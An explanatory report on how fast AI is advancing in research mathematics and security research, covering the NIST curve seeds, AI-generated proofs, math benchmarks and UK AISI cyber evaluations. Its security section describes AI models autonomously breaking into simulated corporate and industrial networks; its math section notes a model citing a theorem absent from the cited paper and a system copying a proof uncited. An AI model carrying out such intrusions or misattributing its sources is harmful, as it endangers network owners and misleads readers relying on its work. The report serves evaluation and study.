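# Whether AI will outpace human experts where results are hard to verify

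## What makes a technical result hard to verify?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write research mathematics and find security flaws in software, often faster than people can read the proofs or fix the programs. Whether these systems will outpace human experts depends partly on how quickly results appear and partly on how quickly someone can verify them. Verifying a result, in the broad sense, means establishing that it is correct, that it answers the question people asked, and that they can rely on it.

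Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes a single multiplication. Computer scientists call a class of problems NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, whether or not anyone knows a quick way to find that evidence. Checking can also be the harder task. A long, fluent argument for a theorem may take little effort to produce, but a reader who doubts it has to go through it line by line.

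### The elliptic-curve seeds

ECDSA, the most widely used standard for cryptography based on elliptic curves, lets a computer sign a message so that others can confirm who sent it. The US standards body NIST adopted it in 2000 with a list of recommended curves. An elliptic curve here is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Some curves would be easy to break, so the designers derived b from a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is impractical to reverse, to prevent anyone from simply picking a convenient b. The input to the hash function, called the seed, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gave no explanation for it.

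People had some reason to be suspicious of the NIST curves, because the NSA did put a backdoor, a hidden weakness for its own use, into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The best story about the curves' seeds, which Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells, was that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas made them by hashing a joke, something like a request for a raise for himself and a colleague. Solinas died in early 2023 without having recovered the phrase. Later that year, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for it, or three times that if the winner gave the money to charity.

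In October 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic claimed the prize, and Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found where the seeds came from. They came from drand48, a standard random number generator, and not from a joke. Somebody had initialized drand48 with the time on the computer's clock, cut its output into 20-byte pieces, and tried the pieces in order until one gave a valid curve. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that for the curve called P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and the 1,842nd piece is the published seed.

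Within two days of receiving the claim, Valsorda had tested it with his own version of the procedure and published his confirmation. The check takes little work because a wrong recipe would almost certainly fail it. A seed has 160 bits, so a wrong recipe would match a given seed by chance about once in 2¹⁶⁰ tries, and this recipe matches several. Thinking of the right recipe had taken years, while searchers followed a false memory about English sentences. Once the recipe is known, even the search is small, because 1997 and 1998 together contain only about 63 million seconds at which the clock could have started the generator.

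### Eight hundred pages on singularities

A shape defined by polynomial equations can have singularities, such as corners, creases or places where it crosses itself. The curve y² = x³, for example, has a sharp point at the origin. Resolving a singularity means finding a smooth shape that maps onto the original and matches it wherever the original was already smooth. A straight line with coordinate t resolves this curve through the map x = t², y = t³. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a resolution always exists in characteristic zero, which covers the ordinary real and complex numbers. In positive characteristic p, adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, as on a clock with p hours. Tools from calculus then fail because the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹, which is zero everywhere. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (February 2026) still treated the general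 problem as open.

That summer somebody posted 800 AI-generated pages that purported to solve it. Li and Litt (2026) discussed the case in *Daniel Litt*, an interview that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 1 September. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had not read the manuscript or found an error in it, but he was sure it was wrong. "Definitely no human has read it," he said. He based his verdict on how big the result would be and on what he believed models could do. That is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but it doesn't establish whether the proof is correct.

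Longer proofs are harder to verify because each page adds another chance of error. Suppose, for illustration, that each page has a one in a thousand chance of containing a fatal mistake, independently of the others. The chance that all 800 pages are sound is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. If a specialist checks the first 400 pages and finds nothing wrong, that chance rises only to 67%. There is also no published seed to compare against at the end. Litt thinks the AI couldn't be trusted to find the error either, because models asked about a short proof of their own will often report that it fails, but might miss the failure in a very long one.

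Three months later, on 6 December, two leading algebraic geometers, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, posted another proof of the same theorem, which an anonymous sender had given them. It covers positive characteristic and the "mixed" setting that includes the integers. The proof is about 4.5 million lines of code for Lean, the most widely used proof assistant. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written as code. The Lean proof is separate from the 800-page document Litt described and does not show that document to be sound. Although the Lean proof is vastly longer, it compiled on their machine in less than a week because its author had spelled out every step. Length is a burden mainly for human readers, who also have to fill in whatever the writer left out.

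### Correct, wanted, usable

Even after checking that a result is correct, people may not know whether it is the result they wanted or whether they can use it.

Correctness is the most familiar question, and it can depend on a small detail. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The authors have since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

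A result can be correct without being the one people wanted, so verifying it includes checking exactly what it states. A month before that release, OpenAI announced that its agents had produced a proof, checked in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that the official prize problem includes versions with such a force, but that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without one. A reader who hears only that AI solved Navier–Stokes may therefore believe something false, even if every step of the proof is right. Computer-checked proofs raise a more specific form of this problem, called statement fidelity, or whether the formal statement in the code means the same as the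 mathematical question. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that an independent review of the Navier–Stokes proof, which included this comparison, was still incomplete in September 2026. For the resolution theorem, a Lean expert connected the code to a standard library of formally stated conjectures and found that it proves the original statement with no extra conditions, according to the Chinese news report *62年菲奖级难题“奇点消解”突破！450万行神秘代码，已通过验证* (凤凰网, 2026).

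Most people who cared about the seeds wanted to know whether the NSA had planted a weakness, and had little interest in the 1990s random number generator itself. Valsorda calculates that somebody free to pick any second in 1997–98, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it, would have had roughly 2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰ options, about a billion. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a technique in 2017 for hiding a weakness, but it needed about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many, so the discovery rules that technique out. The recipe yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has yet found a good explanation for the omissions.

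Another difficulty is using the result. This is hardly an issue for the seeds, since most specialists already trusted the curves and Anthropic told readers that they need not do anything differently. For the resolution theorem, it is most of the difficulty that remains. 凤凰网 reports that nobody yet understands the proof. Bhatt and Kollár posted some expositions alongside the code, but a language model wrote them, and the two mathematicians do not guarantee that they represent the code correctly. An algebraic geometer can cite the theorem today, but adapting the method to a neighbouring problem is harder. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the work of explaining, simplifying and absorbing a proof its digestion, and Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* quotes him describing that stage as "subjective and human-paced."

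### How each field does its checking

Mathematicians traditionally check one another's proofs by refereeing. A journal editor asks one or more specialists, usually unpaid, to read a submitted paper. A referee judges whether the result is new and interesting, concentrates on the steps where arguments of that type tend to fail, reconstructs what the author skipped, and sends back questions. Few referees verify every line. Confidence grows after publication as other people build on the result without finding errors. Refereeing is meant to be a second check, and it presumes that the author has already checked the work and takes responsibility for it. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this presumption fails when one person with a team of AI agents produces more than that person can read, and that additional outside reviews do not replace the author's missing check.

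A proof assistant takes over the line-by-line checking of a proof. Its kernel, the small piece of the program that does the checking and that users have to trust, accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and what came before. The kernel does not check whether the theorem is interesting or whether the author stated the theorem people had in mind.

Verifying a software vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, takes several steps. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard tracks what Claude finds in open-source software. Each report begins as a candidate finding, which is a crash or a suspicion that nobody has reviewed. Outside security firms triage it by reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is real and rating how serious it is. The true positive rate is the share of reviewed findings confirmed as real. It includes duplicates of known flaws and flaws that the maintainers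 (the people who look after the program, many of them volunteers) decline to fix, so a true positive may not lead to a repair.

The next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to write a correction, or patch, before publishing the details. The flaw may also receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Findings can still be miscounted at this stage. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings, mainly because many had turned out to be duplicates of its own other reports. A patch protects only those who install it, and the people who run the affected servers, phones and factory controllers have to do that, often after testing that the new version does not break something else.

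### What it would mean to outpace the experts

An AI system can outpace experts by doing what they cannot. The seeds are a clear example, because capable people had looked for years and failed. A system can also outpace experts by doing more work per day or per dollar, even if each piece is ordinary. A system that works faster than experts may not be cheaper. The Navier–Stokes run took 88 hours, but Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars for it, enough to employ many mathematicians.

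The most demanding sense of "outpace" is adding accepted results faster, counting only findings that have passed the field's checks. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment shows how far accepted results can lag behind raw output. They set off-the-shelf agents to work in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and within weeks had notes, drafts and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review in full. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but nobody knows how many results in the rest would be accepted. The 800 pages on singularities have so far added no accepted theorems to mathematics.

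This is at odds with how people usually describe the two fields, as easy to verify. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, and a reported crash can be checked by trying to reproduce it. Some mathematics is quick to check even without a computer. Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* presents an 1844 conjecture whose counterexample takes only minutes to verify once somebody has explained it. AI developers use automatic tests in training, giving a model a verifiable reward whenever a test succeeds.

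Yet people in both fields say checking is the slow step. Litt said this about AI mathematics in September, at least for long proofs in ordinary prose. Gusev and Bernal Neira call review, rather than production, the scarce resource. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. That is a substantial share, although a scientist who spends a third of the saved time on checking still keeps two-thirds of it. In security, the strain falls on maintainers, who are receiving more reports than before. Anthropic considers how many reports they already have waiting when it decides whom to contact.

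## How fast is AI improving at research mathematics?

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a set of problems fixed in advance and a published result for every one. Famous problems solved one at a time do not show the rate, because outsiders rarely see the failed attempts. Three projects met both requirements in 2026, and their scores differ widely. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved two out of 68 problems on one test, and about a month later, in October, a system built on Astra solved nine out of ten on another.

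### First Proof

First Proof, a project led by Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, tests AI systems on sets of ten results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. A model cannot have memorized the proofs, and the organizers know that each problem has a short one.

The first batch, in February 2026, was a trial run. The organizers posted the problems, gave everyone a week and then released the solutions. They didn't grade the answers or check how much people had helped, so there is no official score to compare with later batches. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems. Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a report that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had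 expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models.

The organizers ran the second batch much more strictly. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they first tried each candidate problem on several strong models with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the final ten. The organizers then ran four systems on their own rented servers for up to 24 hours, with no human input. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which they asked once per problem. The other three were harnesses from university teams, meaning software that calls a model many times, splitting up the problem and checking the drafts.

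Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Each solution got two or three referees and one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. Referees classed revisions as minor rather than major if they thought a competent mathematician could fix the error without further review.

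Between them, the systems passed on seven of the ten problems. Reports differ on the score of the best single system, ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave it "six or seven". The October press release from First Proof (2026) implies seven for ProofCouncil and five for OpenAI's model. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the system's developers, counts six and four out of nine because it leaves out Problem 6, where errors on OpenAI's servers prevented ProofCouncil from submitting anything. OpenAI's model solved that problem, so its two figures agree. The organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too, which may explain the seventh.

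For the third batch, in October, the contributors' proofs could run to 12 pages, up from eight. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof cost more than no proof, and 0.5 counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for a harness called MerLean and three for Siege, which Anthropic supplied and which declined to answer five problems. Humanize, built on a model whose internals anyone can download, scored zero. Two of the entrants allow a comparison with June:

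| System | Second batch (June 2026) | Third batch (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, about $3,200 | 9 of 10, $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model, asked once per problem | 5 of 10, $117 | 7 of 10, $36 |

Astra's seven correct answers cost about $5 each, while ProofCouncil's two extra ones cost more than $900 each. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against attributing that difference to the harness alone, since the two runs also used different models and tools, and against pooling the two batches, since the problems and the scoring changed. The sample is also small. A system with a steady 70% chance of solving each of ten problems would score nine or ten about 15% of the time, so a rise from seven to nine could be luck. The fall in cost is harder to explain by luck.

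The referees' comments give a better idea of what these systems can do. Problem 5 in the second batch asked whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one long-run equilibrium. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had taken four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil's proof took a different route and included a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. On Problem 4, OpenAI's model deduced the answer in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. Guth's paper does not contain that theorem, which was nearly the same as the statement the model had to prove.

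Problem 2 was a variant of Richard Schwartz's theorem that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Three systems passed, all by translating Schwartz's published proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil's version followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would probably have rejected such a proof immediately. It passed because they had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad citations or bad writing.

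By October the citations had improved, though the referees still found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Exposition was weaker. According to First Proof, about a third of ProofCouncil's answers averaged a negative score for exposition, although four others earned full marks.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, avoids the need for referees in its FrontierMath benchmark by asking models for answers instead of proofs. A model submits a few lines of code that return a number or a formula, and a computer compares the result with the stored answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest set, Tier 4, has 43 research-level problems, two of them public.

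Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a run in which GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, solved 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6%.

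Part of that climb came from corrections to the test. In May, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed or removed 42% of the full set. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and dropped seven. When the stored answer is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong, so the older models were probably better than their scores suggested. If no model could have scored on any of those 19 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would be equivalent to about 60% on the other 31, and the improvement from it to GPT-5.5 would be much smaller than it looks.

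OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. Before the correction, these included 28 of the 48 private ones in Tier 4. The evidence suggests that this access did not inflate OpenAI's scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the others, though the samples are small. Claude Fable 5, from a rival company, also reached 88%.

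OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated. Only one Tier 4 problem remains unsolved, so Tier 4 scores can no longer show whether a new model is better than Astra.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks the hundreds of mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. In August 2026 it listed 652 as open. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test made from 68 conjectures that Bloom picked as the most interesting and apparently the hardest. He included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

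The conjectures had no known answers to grade against, so the model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A separate program then checks that the model has not altered the statement and reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of papers up to 2022. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, or 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) settled none.

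Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets, which do not count towards the score, and in these Astra settled three more problems. One was the first problem on Bloom's site, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two form such sets. For example, {1, 2, 4, 8} has 16 subsets with 16 different sums. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set with n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best construction before Astra's, the largest member was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

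Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that reaching all five solutions cost over $220,000. Astra settled two of the five in every attempt (six of six for one, four of four for the other). It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures, so a few more tries at similar budgets would probably not have helped with most of them.

Others have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's large October release. This count includes solutions by anybody, at any cost, with or without AI, so it is not a benchmark score. The change is still remarkable, because nobody had solved any of the 68 in August. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then.

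### How nine out of ten fits with 3%

The two scores come from related systems, since ProofCouncil runs on Astra. Astra alone solved seven of ten First Proof problems at about $3.60 per problem, and two of 68 Erdős conjectures with a budget of up to $300 each. Neither a smaller budget nor a weaker model can therefore explain the gap, although Epoch did use a pre-release version of Astra.

The biggest difference between the First Proof problems and the Erdős conjectures is how people chose them. Every First Proof problem has a short proof that one or a few mathematicians had already found, and contributors to the second batch reported that this took them from several days to four or five months. Mathematicians have worked extensively on most of the Erdős conjectures for decades without settling them, and some may have no short proof.

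Proving results in Lean is a second burden, because Lean rejects small gaps that a referee can accept and needs a formal version of every earlier theorem the proof uses. The AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture was 18 pages of ordinary prose. Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem. A model could find the right idea for an Erdős conjecture and still run out of budget before finishing the code. Astra could also search the web during First Proof, which Epoch's set-up did not allow.

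It is unclear how much of the gap comes from Lean and how much from the mathematics. Someone could find out by letting Astra attempt all 68 conjectures in prose, but specialists would have to read dozens of purported proofs of famous conjectures, most of them presumably wrong.

Scores on tests like these can also change abruptly. If most of the problems in a set are just beyond a model, a modest improvement can let it solve many of them at once, while the same improvement does not change the score on a harder set. Neither the 90% score nor the 3% score can be used to measure how quickly AI is improving unless someone runs the same test on a later model.

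### The problems AI solved in 2026

The year's best-known results came from outside these tests. The amount of human guidance behind them varied a lot, and for several results the public knows little about it.

- **20 May:** OpenAI announced an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, that among n points in a plane the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than any power of n above the first. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained such results.
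- **19 July:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. He said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.
- **1 August:** OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, from an internal version of Astra. Staff chose the problems.
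- **1 September:** Epoch reported Astra's five Erdős solutions, which involved no human guidance.
- **Early September:** OpenAI announced that there are infinitely many pairs of primes at most 186 apart. The bound had been 246 for over a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. OpenAI's wording is that Astra "helped establish" the new one.
- **Early September:** OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force. Mink (2026), in *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem*, reports that the run used 10,000 agents, and that OpenAI was in a dispute with two mathematicians who had spent a year on the same path.
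- **20 November:** Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. By his own account he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.
- **4 December:** An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

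### Tao's four reasons for caution

Terence Tao argued in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that announcements like these are weak evidence of what AI can do in general. Adamczewski and Bloom summarize his four reasons: companies do not report their failures, they often hide their costs, nobody knows how much people guided the work, and the solution may overlap with already published mathematics.

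The complaint about failures applies to the August results. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without finding anything. Ten successes in 12 attempts would mean something very different from ten in 1,000. The October release gave more information, reporting about 372 results from some 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite an earlier project that tried all 353 Erdős statements then in a public Lean collection and settled nine. Neither success rate is directly comparable with Epoch's 3%, because each project used a different list, but both are much lower than a reader of the headlines might guess.

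Costs have become somewhat clearer. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of the August problems, but this covers only the problems it solved. If it had failed on nine problems for each one it solved, and spent as much on each failure, the cost per solution would have been closer to $20,000. Epoch, which counted its failures, spent $300 per attempt and succeeded 3% of the time, for an average of about $10,000 per solution. Its additional, less systematic attempts cost far more per solution. The Navier–Stokes run cost an estimated sum in the millions.

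Human guidance is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. First Proof's second and third batches and the Erdős benchmark rule out human guidance, so AI can solve some research problems alone. The Jacobian and Riemann results came from a professional mathematician working with a model, and nobody has shown that the model would have found them without help.

Choosing the question may also be a large part of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have both since proved one of the August results in an ordinary chat window. The result is that there are nonsofic groups, which finite permutations cannot approximate. This suggests that the older models could already have found a proof if someone had asked. It isn't a clean test, because whoever asked them already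 knew which problems had been solved.

Tao's last concern, overlap with the literature, had already arisen in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know of when he listed the problems as open on his website. The main results of 2026 are different, because specialists had worked on these problems for years and would have known of a published answer. A weaker kind of overlap is still possible, in which a small change to a known method settles a problem that people had assumed was deep. Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only routine techniques, but he makes exceptions for three, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls their solution a "watershed moment".

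Failures, costs and guidance therefore still make it hard to calculate a rate from the announcements, while overlap with the literature has become a weaker objection. None of these four issues is a reason to doubt the proofs. The best evidence on pace comes from the fixed lists of problems. Astra solved two more First Proof problems than its predecessor did four months earlier, at less than a third of the cost. A quarter of Bloom's hardest Erdős conjectures were resolved between August and late October.

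Mathematicians' use of AI grew about as quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of that increase may have come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

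## How fast is AI improving at security research?

Security researchers measure how long a task an AI model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. For the best models, that length has doubled every five or six months since 2024. Researchers also test whether models can break into simulated company networks, and software makers count the flaws that models find in real programs. Results on all three measures improved sharply during 2026, but each measure leaves out part of what a security expert does.

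### Measuring a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed this measure, and other groups have adapted it to security.

The first step is to find out how long experts need for each task. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

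Researchers then run a model on every task and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. For example, if a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, and its 50% horizon is three hours, its odds are 1 to 1 at three hours, 2 to 1 at 90 minutes, and 4 to 1 at 45 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 45 minutes.

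AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The model may need more or less time than the expert. AISI also warns that task length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

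The last step is to plot the best models' horizons against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did this using 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. That is a 360-fold increase, or about 8.5 doublings (2⁸·⁵ ≈ 360) in seven years, which gives a doubling time of about 9.9 months. Lyptus's own figure, which also uses the models in between, is 9.8 months.

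### Faster growth since 2024

AISI first published a doubling time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes horizons rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It revised the estimate in February 2026. Both AISI and Lyptus find faster growth when they start from a later date:

| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
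| Lyptus, via The Decoder | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Since early 2023 | 50% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus, via The Decoder | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

AISI's two figures cover different periods, so the drop from 8 months to 4.7 does not mean that progress sped up that much over one winter. AISI had also described the 8-month figure as an upper bound. It says the faster trend began in late 2024, when AI companies started releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

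The newer estimate is based on few models, but when AISI left out each one in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than both of AISI's trends predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were too easy to settle the question. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. If a model never fails, AISI can't estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to 80%.

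A security project can take an expert weeks or months, and people spent years searching for the elliptic-curve seeds. The trend up to 12 hours is weak evidence about projects this long, because they may require abilities that a one-day task doesn't test, such as noticing after a week that the whole approach is wrong.

### How much depends on the budget

A horizon also depends on how much computing the researchers allow. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and Lyptus two million. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million instead, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or as much as ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured.

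This is one reason why researchers disagree much more about the length of the horizon than about its growth. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls measuring a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025, when AISI's figure was over an hour. Peters had combined five existing benchmarks and allowed one attempt per task. Yet his doubling time of roughly five months is close to the more recent estimates from AISI and Lyptus. A model's "three-hour" horizon therefore depends partly on how it is measured, but the rate of growth looks fairly robust.

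The low token limits probably make that growth look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the same limit can hold back a new model more. AISI keeps the limit because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

### Simulated networks

Breaking into a company's network takes a long series of steps, and a failure at one step can end the attempt. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and divides the attack into 32 steps.

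AI's progress on multi-step cyber attacks was gradual at first. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of ten million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. The best single run reached step 22.

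AISI estimated that the 22 steps completed in that run represented about six of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole range, so the remaining ten steps held more than half the work. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, as a later AISI post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the expert's time at roughly 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, one of AISI's two ranges. A newer version finished it in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 managed three of ten. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The best earlier run on that range had reached step three of seven.

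These networks were small and undefended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in. For its next major test, Zero Energy, AISI spent five months building a network with much stronger security and no deliberate way in. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

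Two OpenAI models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
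| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

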